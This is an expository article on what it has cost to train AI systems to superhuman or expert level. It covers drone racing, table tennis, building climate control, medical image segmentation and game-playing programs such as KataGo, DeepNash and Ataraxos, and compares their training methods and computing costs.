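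The Abu Dhabi competition in April 2025 was a more independent test. The organisers supplied the drones, designed the course and banned external tracking, so each autonomous drone had to rely on one camera and its motion sensors. The Delft drone faced three world-champion pilots in a knockout over two laps of an 11-gate track. It won the first round in 17.18 seconds and the second in 16.59, and neither opponent finished. It also won the final, although neither side recorded a time. No human pilot in the knockout finished under 19 seconds. The drone was clearly faster, but three races are too few to measure how reliable it was.

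At the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing by five races to four, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. The drone often flew faster, but it crashed more and couldn't recover after hitting a gate. A senior researcher on TII Racing's team said that unfamiliar lighting could also affect the drone's camera. Her team had spent a year preparing, even though PPO and much of the research on drone racing were already public.

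A team from the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind has also raced several drones at once against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained their policy with PPO and self-play. All the drones had identical hardware, and each race was three laps of a seven-gate track. In solo flight, the policy's best time was 16.065 seconds and Schaepper's was 17.109.

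| Race | Average share completed by the policy | Average share completed by Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper, 5 races | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper, 4 races | 92% | 58% |

Schaepper never crashed when flying alone, but he usually trailed in the races and took more risks to catch up. The policy had an important advantage because a motion-capture system gave it every drone's position, while Schaepper had only a camera view. The policy outperformed one champion on a track equipped with motion capture, but the close final in Abu Dhabi suggests that drones relying on their own cameras were not yet reliably better than the best pilots.

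Robots have improved quickly at table tennis. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot that won 13 of 29 matches. It beat every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players, but lost to all of the most advanced players.

Sony AI's robot, Ace, played stronger opponents in April 2025. It won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. According to heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*, the elite players have more than ten years of experience and train for about 20 hours a week. In December 2025, Ace won one of two matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. Between February and April 2026, it beat seven ranked professionals under official rules,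 as Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports. One of them was Miyuu Kihara, 26th in the world in women's singles. These wins put Ace at a professional level, but they don't show that it could reliably beat the best players.

### How much the learning algorithm contributes

OpenAI's hand, the Delft drone and the Zurich drones all used PPO, so the algorithm cannot explain why some versions of these systems worked much better than others. Several comparisons suggest that sensing and hardware made a large difference.

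In the Delft team's tests, simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates did not, because the simulator left out errors in the vision system. M17 crashed in two of its seven flights, both times because hard turns pushed the accelerometer beyond its 16 g limit and the drone lost track of its position. Without changing the policy, the team then made the drone switch to accelerations predicted by its physical model whenever the readings looked wrong. M17 completed two of four flights without this correction and all three with it, though the numbers are small.

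Hardware mattered for the robot hand too. When Andrychowicz and colleagues locked one joint in the wrist, the median number of rotations rose from 13 to 28.5. Replacing motion capture of the block with cameras and a vision network lowered the median only slightly, from 13 to 11.5.

Ace also depended on its sensors and hardware, not just its learning algorithm. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) lists high-speed robot hardware, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and a vision system that measures the ball's spin in real time. The robot can't respond to spin that its sensors don't detect, or reach a ball if its arm is too slow.

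The learning method still matters. In simulated races between four drones, policies trained alone collided at the first gate 85% of the time because they all chose the same line. Geles and colleagues trained their policy against a varied pool of opponents, including its own earlier versions. They also designed a network that could take in any number of rivals, and simulated the air that each drone pushes down onto others. These changes halved the collisions compared with policies trained alone, and added only 0.03 seconds to the average lap. Moving from solo flight to group racing required new research, even though PPO stayed the same.

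These experiments changed different parts of different robots, so their results can't be combined into a single percentage for the algorithm's contribution. Under the cost identity, though, PPO cost all three teams almost nothing, and they had to do most of the other work themselves.

### Reusing trained weights

Reusing trained weights can save some of the work of training a robot. M16 started from M17's weights, and OpenAI's team did the same for the hand with the locked wrist because they had trouble training it from scratch. They also retrained the block policy on an eight-sided prism. It learned to turn the prism in simulation, but on the real hand it achieved a median of only 5 rotations, compared with 13 for the block. The team had designed the randomisations for the block and suspected that the prism needed further tuning.

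Robot foundation models extend this idea. Developers train one large network on data from many tasks, and often many robots, then adapt it to a new task with demonstrations, usually recorded while a person operates the robot. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model could learn new short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. If each demonstration lasted one minute, recording them would take less than two hours, and the new task would not need its own simulator or reward.

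Demonstrations suit tasks that people can do well by remote control, such as folding clothes. They are less useful for superhuman performance, because a model that only copies people has no direct way of surpassing them. Reinforcement learning can improve the model afterwards, but the builder again needs a reward and a safe place for the robot to practise.

### Heating and cooling buildings

Buildings provide a clearer test of how much performance is lost by sharing one policy. They obey the same physics but differ in size, insulation, climate and equipment. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 simulated buildings of six types for *Building2Building*. A controller for a house sets two quantities, such as the temperature and flow of the supplied air, while one for a medium-sized office sets 36. PPO can train a new controller for either, but an ordinary network with two outputs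 can't control a building that needs 36.

The reward balances comfort against energy use:

reward = −(mean squared temperature error) / τ_T − w × (energy use) / τ_E

If two rooms are 1°C and 3°C from their targets, the mean squared error is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. The weight w sets the importance of saving energy. Without the two divisors, the same w would represent different trade-offs in different buildings. A building that used ten times as much energy per square metre as another would have an energy penalty ten times larger. Engineers therefore often adjust w by hand for each building. Taboga and colleagues instead set the divisors from the building type and the results of a baseline controller, so that one value of w represents a similar trade-off in every building. DreamerV3 uses rescaling for much the same reason.

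The researchers then compared three ways of controlling 100 simulated houses, where the only goal was to keep the temperature constant. They trained a specialist for each house, a shared policy on many other houses, and a second shared policy that also received facts such as floor area and year of construction. The specialists did best by a substantial margin. The extra facts helped the second shared policy, but both shared policies controlled a few houses badly. A shared policy could be used in a new house without further training, whereas a specialist would need its own simulator and training run.

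In another experiment, one policy learned to control equipment in shops, restaurants and two sizes of office. Its network had separate input and output layers for each type of equipment, so the policy could work with different numbers of controls. On 20 buildings it had not trained on, the policy beat a standard rule-based controller in some cases.

All of these tests took place in simulation. Taboga and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy trained in a calibrated simulator was deployed directly in a real building. They also cite a review of more than 100 field trials of advanced building controls, which found inconsistent energy savings. Few of those trials reported the cost of connecting the controller to the building, so it is hard to know whether cheaper training would make the whole system much cheaper.

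## Vision: reusing network designs and trained weights

Taboga and colleagues' specialist controllers beat their shared ones, but in computer vision one shared network often matches the specialists.

Vision tasks also lack some of the most expensive parts of a reinforcement learning project. To teach a network to find tumours, a builder needs scans and labels (the correct answers), but no simulator or reward function. Inputs also vary less from task to task than they do in board games. A photograph of a street and one of a skin lesion are both grids of pixels, and many of the same edges and textures help to interpret them. Builders can therefore take a network already trained on a huge image collection and reuse its features, the numbers it computes to represent each part of an image. A new task may need only a small added layer and some labels.

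### Network designs that moved between fields

Builders reuse designs as well as weights. Residual networks, which Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft developed for image recognition in 2015, add each block's input x to the result of its calculation:

output = x + F(x)

A residual block adds a learned function F(x) to its input x. When changing the input wouldn't help, the block can learn to keep F(x) near zero and pass the input on, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Part of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from this design.

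Transformers began in machine translation in 2017. A transformer takes in a sequence of items, such as words, and lets each one draw information from the others. Vision researchers adopted the design by cutting images into patches and treating each patch as an item. For example, a 512×512 image becomes 1,024 patches of 16×16 pixels. AlphaTensor's network and Dreamer 4's world model also use transformers.

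A borrowed design may still need a lot of data. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) recall in *DINOv3* that a private collection of 300 million labelled images helped researchers adapt transformers to vision, and that matching the results without those images took substantial effort.

### nnU-Net: a configuration for each dataset

In medical image segmentation, the network design is already settled, but other work remains. The task is to mark which pixels of an image, or voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of a scan, belong to an organ or a tumour. The standard design since 2015 has been the U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages to capture its overall layout and then enlarges it to trace outlines.

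The usual measure of success is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. If the prediction covers 100 pixels, the true region covers 120 and they share 88, the score is 176/220, or 0.8. Researchers often multiply the score by 100 and report it in Dice points.

Scans differ in size, resolution and contrast, so settings that work for one dataset can fail on the next. DreamerV3's developers dealt with a similar problem by rescaling the data to suit one configuration. nnU-Net ("no new net"), a free program developed mainly at the German Cancer Research Center, calculates a new configuration for each dataset. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, divide its settings into three groups:

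| Group | Settings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Basic U-Net design, loss, optimiser, length of training, random distortion of training images | 1,000 rounds of 250 batches; a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and falls almost linearly to zero |
| Derived by rule | Voxel size, brightness scaling, patch size, number of network stages, batch size | One brightness scale for a whole set of CT scans, but a separate one for each MRI scan |
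| Found by trial | Which U-Net to use, whether to combine two, whether to delete stray fragments | The choice with the best Dice score on held-out training cases |

The rules matter most for three-dimensional scans, which are often too large to fit in a graphics processor's memory. nnU-Net proceeds as follows:

1. It resamples every scan to a common voxel size, normally the median for the dataset.
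2. It starts with a patch (the block of voxels that the network sees at once) as large as the median scan.
3. It sets the number of times the network halves the resolution, stopping before any side falls below four voxels.
4. It estimates the memory needed. If the patch is too big, it trims the side that is longest relative to the scan and recalculates the network.
5. If it had to trim the patch, it trains on two patches at a time. Otherwise it uses the spare memory for a larger batch.

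The rules also adapt the network to the shape of the voxels. In one set of prostate scans, the slices are typically 3.6 mm apart, but the pixels within a slice are 0.62 mm apart. The network therefore halves the resolution within each slice twice, bringing the pixel spacing to 2.48 mm, before it starts halving the resolution in all three directions.

In its trials, nnU-Net compares a two-dimensional U-Net, a three-dimensional one and, for large scans, a pair in which the second network refines the first one's rough result. It trains each network five times, holding out a different fifth of the cases each time, which makes 10 runs for small scans and 20 for large ones. At about 9 GPU-hours a run, a typical figure from later tests, and $2 per GPU-hour, the computing costs $180 to $360, and the user doesn't have to tune anything.

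### How well the rules have held up

Isensee and colleagues developed the rules on ten datasets, then applied them unchanged to nine more. Across all 19, nnU-Net set the best published result on 29 of 49 tasks, competing against many systems that experts had each built for a single task. Helmholtz's *nnU-Net* software page gives a later count of first place in 33 of 55 tasks.

A 2019 contest on kidney tumours suggests why this worked. The top 15 entries all used relatives of the three-dimensional U-Net, but other teams with the same type of network finished throughout the rankings, largely because they had configured it differently. Specialised work could still help on unusual data. nnU-Net came sixth of 39 at finding the gaps between nerve cells in electron microscope images, and its developers thought that winning might take a different loss function and special image preparation.

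Researchers went on publishing new designs that supposedly beat the U-Net. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, retested many of them on six datasets, and most failed to beat the original nnU-Net. Here are some of the results for kidney tumours and abdominal organs:

| Method | Type of network | Kidney tumours (Dice) | Abdominal organs (Dice) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
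| Original nnU-Net | Convolutional | 86.0 | 88.6 | 9 |
| nnU-Net, largest residual version | Convolutional | 88.7 | 89.7 | 66 |
| MedNeXt, larger-kernel version | Convolutional | 87.7 | 89.7 | 233 |
| SwinUNETRV2 | Transformer | 84.1 | 86.2 | 15 |
| nnFormer | Transformer | 75.9 | 81.6 | 8 |

Some reported advances came from unfair comparisons. U-Mamba's developers had credited its gains to its new layers, but removing those layers made almost no difference. The gains came from residual connections, which the U-Net it was compared with lacked.

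The team that ran these tests also develops nnU-Net, so it had an interest in the outcome. But Kutlusan and Li (2026) provide some independent support in *Medical Image Segmentation*. They trained a plain U-Net with nnU-Net's recipe to find polyps in colonoscopy images, and on one test set it scored 0.226 higher than the published result for a standard U-Net.

### Pretrained networks with frozen weights

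nnU-Net reuses a design and a set of rules, but normally trains its weights from scratch. DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, provides the weights. It is a transformer with 6.7 billion parameters that learned from about 1.7 billion images without any labels.

Siméoni and colleagues froze these weights and trained only new layers on top. On COCO, a standard test of finding objects in photographs, the system scored 66.1, while the best competing system, whose developers had retrained the whole network for the task, scored 66.0. On ADE20k, which involves sorting every pixel into one of 150 categories, it tied with the best specialised system at 63.0.

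The added part was sometimes large, though. A single linear layer, with roughly 600,000 weights, was enough to score 55.9 on ADE20k. Raising the score to 63.0 took an added network of 927 million weights, which the team first trained on two other labelled datasets.

Satellite images were a harder test because they look so different from ordinary photographs. The team trained a second DINOv3 on 493 million of them, changing only the colour scaling and the length of training, so the algorithm transferred with almost no tuning. Between them, the two frozen models set new records on 12 of 15 tasks, and the one trained on ordinary web images was often better. It averaged 75.9 on six tasks such as mapping crops and tree crowns, compared with 75.0 for the satellite version and 72.9 for the best earlier model.

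Specialised training did help with measuring tree height. On a French dataset, the satellite version's average error was 2.02 metres, compared with 2.17 for the web version. A specialised system also scored slightly higher than the web version at outlining objects such as vehicles seen from above, with 71.9 to 71.4.

### Medical images need more adaptation

Meta's *Segment Anything* models need no added layer. The user supplies a prompt, and the model outlines the matching objects. *SAM 3* (2025) reports that the latest version, which accepts short phrases as prompts, was twice as accurate as existing systems at this task.

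SAM 3 often fails on medical images without further training. *Medical SAM3* (2026) compares the model before and after fine-tuning, which means training the existing weights further on new data. With text prompts alone, its Dice score rose from 65.7 to 91.6 for fetal heads in ultrasound images, and from 16.3 to 43.8 for breast cancer tissue in microscope images.

Segmentation models do much better when given a box around the target. *MedSAM3* (2025) found that boxes brought SAM 3 close to conventional supervised systems, and sometimes past them. In real use someone has to draw the box, but researchers often derive it from the correct answer, which makes the test easier. Even with such boxes, *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) reported that the original SAM scored 0.394 below a specialist model at outlining cell nuclei.

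General medical training may not be enough either. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes MedSAM, a version of SAM fine-tuned on more than 1.5 million medical examples. MedSAM scored 8 to 15 points lower than nnU-Net on organs such as the bladder and prostate. A smaller version matched nnU-Net only after fine-tuning on the task itself.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. Kutlusan and Li adapted DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

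new weights = W + sBA

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. In the smallest DINOv2, W has 384 × 384 = 147,456 weights. If A and B are 32 numbers wide, they have 2 × 384 × 32 = 24,576 weights in total. Kutlusan and Li adapted 24 such matrices and added a final layer of 385 parameters, for a total of 590,209 parameters, or 2.7% of the full network. This matched or beat full fine-tuning in Dice score on all five polyp test sets.

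Pretrained weights can also be a poor fit for the shape of the data. *nnFoundation* (Ulrich Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a network on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans. On a pancreas dataset with widely spaced slices, the network scored 61.8 with a fixed design, less than the 63.7 of an nnU-Net trained from scratch. Reshaping the pretrained network using nnU-Net's rules raised its score to 67.0. Across 34 segmentation datasets, the paper's model beat nnU-Net by an average of 1.9 points, and none of the rival pretrained models beat nnU-Net.

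### What one new task costs

Pretraining is expensive, but its developers pay for it once. At $2 per GPU-hour, DINOv3's main training run (61,440 GPU-hours) would cost about $123,000, and the whole project (roughly 9 million GPU-hours) about $18 million. This spending falls under shared research in the cost identity.

For the next task, labels are likely to cost far more than computing. The table uses an illustrative labelling cost of $100 per scan, based on an expert taking one hour to outline the targets.

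| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels, small set | 10 scans | $1,000 |
| Training labels, large set | 200 scans | $20,000 |
| One full training run of a large nnU-Net | 35 GPU-hours | $70 |
| Fine-tuning a similar pretrained network for 15% as long | About 5 GPU-hours | $10 |
| Test labels from two other hospitals | 200 scans | $20,000 |

The 15% comes from Ulrich Harsy and colleagues, whose pretrained network kept 99% of its performance when they cut fine-tuning from 1,000 rounds to 150. That saves only $60 a run here. Needing fewer labels would save much more. With ten labelled scans, pretraining raised the average score by 3 points, although this doesn't mean that ten scans were as good as 200. For polyps, Kutlusan and Li found that the adapted model led a U-Net by 0.101 when there were 130 training images, but the two were level when there were 1,305.

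Reuse does little to reduce the cost of testing. Kutlusan and Li trained their models on 479 breast images and needed 512 more, from two other institutions, to test how well they worked elsewhere. Trials in working hospitals would add to the cost.

### "Superhuman" vision and the next hospital

In vision, "superhuman" has usually meant beating a human error rate on a fixed set of images. In 2015, He and colleagues reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories in which the program gets five guesses per image. The human error rate was 5.1%, which came mainly from one person who had practised the task. Beating that rate is a much weaker standard than beating the best practitioners.

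Segmentation scores can't easily establish superhuman performance, because they measure agreement with outlines that people drew, and those outlines are not fully reliable. Kutlusan and Li inspected four groups of near-identical breast images and found that annotators had outlined the same scans differently.

A high score on one collection may also not carry over to another. DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored 87.3% and 88.4% on ImageNet, but 66.4% and 79.0% on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. Kutlusan and Li measured the same effect between medical institutions:

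| Test images | Plain U-Net (Dice) | Adapted DINOv2 (Dice) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound, same source as training | 0.818 | 0.803 |
| Breast ultrasound, second institution | 0.655 | 0.713 |
| Breast ultrasound, third institution | 0.632 | 0.705 |
| Polyps, same source as training | 0.880 | 0.888 |
| Polyps, outside collection | 0.632 | 0.698 |

The adapted model did better on all eight outside test sets, although one of them duplicated images from another. However, it missed 13 polyps completely, most of them probably small, while the plain U-Net always marked something. DINOv2 divides a small image into a coarse grid of patches, which may explain the misses.

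More pretraining reduces the accuracy lost on data from new sites or scanners but doesn't eliminate the loss. In seven tests on such data, Ulrich Harsy and colleagues' pretrained model fell from 84.4 Dice points to 74.9, while a network trained from scratch scored 70.4. The pretrained model kept 88.8% of its original score, compared with 87.4% for the other network, so most of its advantage on the new data came from its higher original accuracy.

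## What it has cost to reach superhuman play

A long match against a champion can show whether a program is superhuman at a two-player game, while it is hard to say when a program that reads medical scans has become superhuman. Teams have also built programs for the same game several years apart and published the hardware they used. Because the task is the same, comparing these programs shows how far the cost of training has fallen.

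A flat rate of $2 per GPU-hour puts the programs on a common scale but does not account for differences between processors. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does far more work in an hour than its V100 from 2017.

### Go with 27 graphics processors

DeepMind never published the full cost of AlphaGo Zero. Its paper says that 64 graphics processors trained the network but doesn't say how many machines played the games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. At 200 moves a game, that is about 390 million seconds of play, enough to keep 1,500 machines busy for three days.

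The computation used to train later programs is better documented. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo and compared the computation used to train it with that used for AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. The AlphaZero figure is for a longer run than the 34-hour one in DeepMind's first paper on the program. TPUs are Google's AI chips.

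| Program | Hardware and time | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs for several days | 359,000 | $718,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s for 13 to 14 days | 648,000 | $1.3 million |
| KataGo | About 27 V100s for 19 days | 12,300 | $25,000 |

KataGo therefore cost about a fiftieth as much as ELF OpenGo. It was also slightly stronger, winning 239 of 400 games when both programs did the same amount of search. Wu did not test KataGo against professionals, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four players in the world's top 30.

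Both programs trained on V100s, so better chips explain none of the difference. To find the cause, Wu removed KataGo's new techniques one at a time, trained each reduced version for about two days, and estimated how much longer it would need to reach the full version's strength.

| Technique | What it does | Extra training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search effort | Searches thoroughly on a quarter of turns and quickly on the rest | 1.37× |
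| Forced tries and pruning | Gives unusual moves a minimum amount of search, then removes the wasted tries from the training data | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | Lets distant parts of the board influence each other inside the network | 1.60× |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to guess the opponent's next move too | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | Trains the network to guess who will own each point, and the final margin | 1.65× |
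| Go-specific inputs | Supplies facts such as which stones the opponent can capture by force | 1.55× |

KataGo resolves a conflict in AlphaZero's training by varying how thoroughly it searches on each turn. The value estimate learns from one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games, while the policy learns by copying the search, so it benefits from slow, thorough searches. For most of its training, KataGo used 1,000 simulations for a thorough search and 200 for a quick one. This averaged 400 per turn, so it could play about 2.5 times as many games as a program that used 1,000 on every turn. It trained only on the turns with a thorough search.

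Predicting ownership helps because the result of a game contains very little information. If a player loses after misjudging one corner, the result doesn't show where the mistake was, but a wrong prediction about who would own that corner does.

The six factors multiply to about 9.1, with a factor of 3.6 from the four that don't depend on Go and 2.6 from the two that do. That leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu suspects that several techniques would have shown larger effects in longer runs, and that differences in infrastructure and implementation account for some of the rest. KataGo also began with a small network that needed about a twenty-fourth as much computation per evaluation as its final one.

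The general techniques save more in some games than in others. KataGo varies its training games by sampling the opening moves and sometimes branching off to a different move, but *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) found that this helped only marginally in Connect Four. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) also warns that the value of KataGo's methods depends on the game.

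The cost also depends on how strong a program has to be. Training KataGo's later networks had taken more than 15,000 V100-days by 2022, about 29 times as much as the original run. At $2 per V100-hour, that would cost at least $720,000.

### Stratego: from millions of dollars to thousands

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the enemy flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, whereas Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, so the search methods that worked in poker would need too much computation in Stratego.

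DeepMind's DeepNash learned to play Stratego without search. Its algorithm, R-NaD, penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Once learning settles, the new policy becomes the reference and the process repeats, which keeps self-play from cycling through the same strategies. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that DeepNash trained on 1,024 TPU nodes. It trained for 7.21 million steps of 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games in all.

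DeepNash also relied on an expert's help. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, looked for weaknesses in successive versions, and the developers added rules to correct some of them. One rule assumes that a spy would always attack a known marshal, the highest-ranking piece, so the program stops treating an enemy piece as a possible spy if it passes up the chance.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, an online games site, and reached third place in its rankings. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival program called Ataraxos, argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that these results overstate DeepNash's strength. Most top players had already left Gravon, and those who remained did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration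 games and lost 9, including one to Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

Ataraxos's results against people are strong evidence of superhuman play. It played Niemeijer 20 times over three weeks, winning 15 games, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for every win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

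Sokota and colleagues trained the players on 16 H100s for seven days. They then spent four days on four H100s training a separate network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces:

16 × 7 × 24 + 4 × 4 × 24 = 2,688 + 384 = 3,072 GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, this comes to about $6,100. The researchers estimate that, at 2025 prices, it cost less than $8,000 and DeepNash's training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. One of DeepNash's developers recalled that its training took two to three months.

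### How Ataraxos learns

Ataraxos's networks start from random weights and learn from games against themselves. The network that moves the pieces minimises PPO's clipped objective with two added penalties:

loss = −min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A) + 0.1 × KL(new ‖ old) + α × KL(new ‖ random)

Here "new" is the policy in training, "old" is the policy that played the games, and "random" is a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then moves it at random. The "old" term limits the size of each change to the policy. The "random" term keeps the program unpredictable and so harder to exploit.

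The researchers found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had to fall together with α, the weight of the penalties that pull the program towards random play. In training iteration n, α is 0.05 / n^0.3, so it falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 by iteration 40,000. Over the same period the learning rate falls from 0.0001 to 0.000005. If α fell too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable and stopped learning.

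Ataraxos also trains on only the quarter of moves where the outcome differed most from the prediction, in either direction (the largest positive or negative advantages). This made each iteration about 2.5 times faster and improved the final result.

Before each move in a real game, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces and plays out 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long. It then shifts its policy towards the moves that did best. This search takes about 1.26 seconds on one H100 and raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218.

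Sokota and colleagues then used the same design for three more games, including Hanabi, in which players cooperate without seeing their own cards, and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

| Game | Training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | 16 H100s for 7 days, 4 for 4 days | 3,072 | $6,144 | Beat Niemeijer 15–1, with 4 draws |
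| Barrage Stratego, with 8 pieces a side | 4 H100s for 12 days, 1 for 2 days | 1,200 | $2,400 | Won four 50-game series against three of the top four players |
| Dou dizhu | 4 H100s for 2 days and 8 hours | 224 | $448 | Beat the two leading programs |
| Hanabi, for each number of players | 1 L40 (a cheaper processor) for 3 days | 72 | Under $150 | Set record average scores |

These figures approximate the marginal cost of training, because one team moved one design from game to game. Superhuman results exist only for the two forms of Stratego, because the other programs played no matches against people. The design also needed changes. For Barrage, the team used a smaller network, a constant learning rate and a shallower search. For dou dizhu, they chose a different optimiser and split each play into a series of smaller choices. For Hanabi, they took the network designs from earlier work.

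### Generals.io: a faster simulator in place of human help

Straka's two agents for the online war game Generals.io show how a developer can use computing in place of human effort. Straka built the first agent, zero v3, for a master's thesis.

That agent won too rarely to learn from scratch, so it began by imitating human games. According to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, Straka cut 347,000 replays to 16,320 for training, keeping only games with active players, at least one of them strong. Both players had sat idle in many of the original games, and a network trained on all the replays learned to do nothing.

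Self-play then took the agent from about the top 150 players to the top 100, but it attacked constantly and lost to people who defended well. To change its style, Straka used potential-based reward shaping. This method gives every position s a potential φ(s) and adds the change in potential to each reward:

shaped reward = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

φ = c₁ log(land ratio) + c₂ log(army ratio) + c₃ log(castle ratio)

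Each ratio divides the agent's total by the opponent's, so the potential is zero when the two are level and rises as the agent gets ahead. The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the importance of each resource. An agent that gains land receives a reward immediately instead of hundreds of turns later.

The extra rewards cancel out over a whole game. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential φ goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.1, then returns to 0 at the end, as the method requires. The extra rewards are +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, which add up to zero. From any later position s, the remaining extra rewards add up to −φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so they can't change which move is best. Nor can an agent collect endless points by gaining and losing the same territory.

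This guarantee covers only the best possible policy, not what an agent learns in limited time. With different weights, Straka got one agent that expanded, another that hoarded its army and a third that went after castles, and all three easily beat the unshaped agent. After Straka added a pool of three past opponents, zero v3 reached the top 25, though most of that rise probably came from the shaping. Zero v3 won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the strongest hand-written program.

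All this help made up for a shortage of games, so Straka rewrote the simulator in JAX, a library that compiles numerical code to run on graphics processors. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two versions on matching equipment:

| Simulator | Hardware | Turns a second |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64-thread server | 8,800 |
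| Rewritten | The same server | 684,000 |
| Rewritten | One H200 graphics processor | 42.8 million |

Better software made the simulator about 78 times faster on the same machine, and moving it to a graphics processor made it another 63 times faster. The players in these tests moved at random. In real training, a neural network has to choose each move and learn from the results, which takes up most of the time once the simulator is this fast. One H200 processed only about 29,000 turns a second in training, and Straka puts the practical gain in training speed at about a hundredfold.

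The new agent learned without human games, shaping or past opponents, but it needed an easier version of the game at the start. Straka and colleagues first placed the two generals 2 to 6 cells apart, so that even a beginner would sometimes win, then widened the gap in five stages to the normal distance of at least 17 cells.

The evidence that shaping had become unnecessary is mixed. Straka first reported that shaping slowed learning and made it unstable. In a more careful test, with four runs for each type of reward, agents trained with shaping were 150 Elo points ahead after 24 hours and 90 points ahead after 48. The final agent trained on about ten times as much experience as those runs, and the researchers expect the gap to keep narrowing. Shaping therefore still helps a developer with one graphics processor and two days, but superhuman play doesn't require it.

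### What Generals.io borrowed from Stratego

Several of the new agent's parts came from Ataraxos:

- The network is a transformer adapted from Ataraxos's.
- The agent trains only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages. In 24-hour tests this doubled the number of training iterations, and agents that used some form of the filter finished 150 to 250 Elo points higher.
- In real games, the agent uses a running average of its weights from about the last thousand iterations. This was worth 65 Elo points on average after the early stages of training, and 32 by the end.
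- The learning rate follows almost the same formula.

Even the limit on the size of each update, 0.267, is the same as in Ataraxos. But not every setting carried over. Ataraxos gives errors in its value estimates a weight of 1 when it trains the network that moves the pieces. In Generals.io that weight ruined training, so Straka went back to the usual 0.5. The learning rate also had to be chosen carefully, although its range mattered more than exactly how it declined.

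The final run took seven days on four H200s, or 672 GPU-hours, which would cost $1,344 at $2 per GPU-hour. By September 2026 the agent had won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu, the other top-rated human. It also led all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. Together these results are strong evidence that the agent is superhuman, although the record against shimatetsu is less conclusive.

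### A cheap poker program and an expensive StarCraft one

Low training costs date back to at least 2019, when Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. It computed its basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, without graphics processors. Brown and Sandholm estimated the cost as about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

Pluribus used counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from game theory. The program plays against itself and records how much better each alternative action would have done, called that action's regret. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regrets for raising, calling and folding are 3, 1 and −2, it raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds.

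The program was cheap partly because its developers knew so much about poker. They grouped similar hands and considered only a few bet sizes, which made the game far smaller. This knowledge was little use in Stratego, which has vastly more hidden information.

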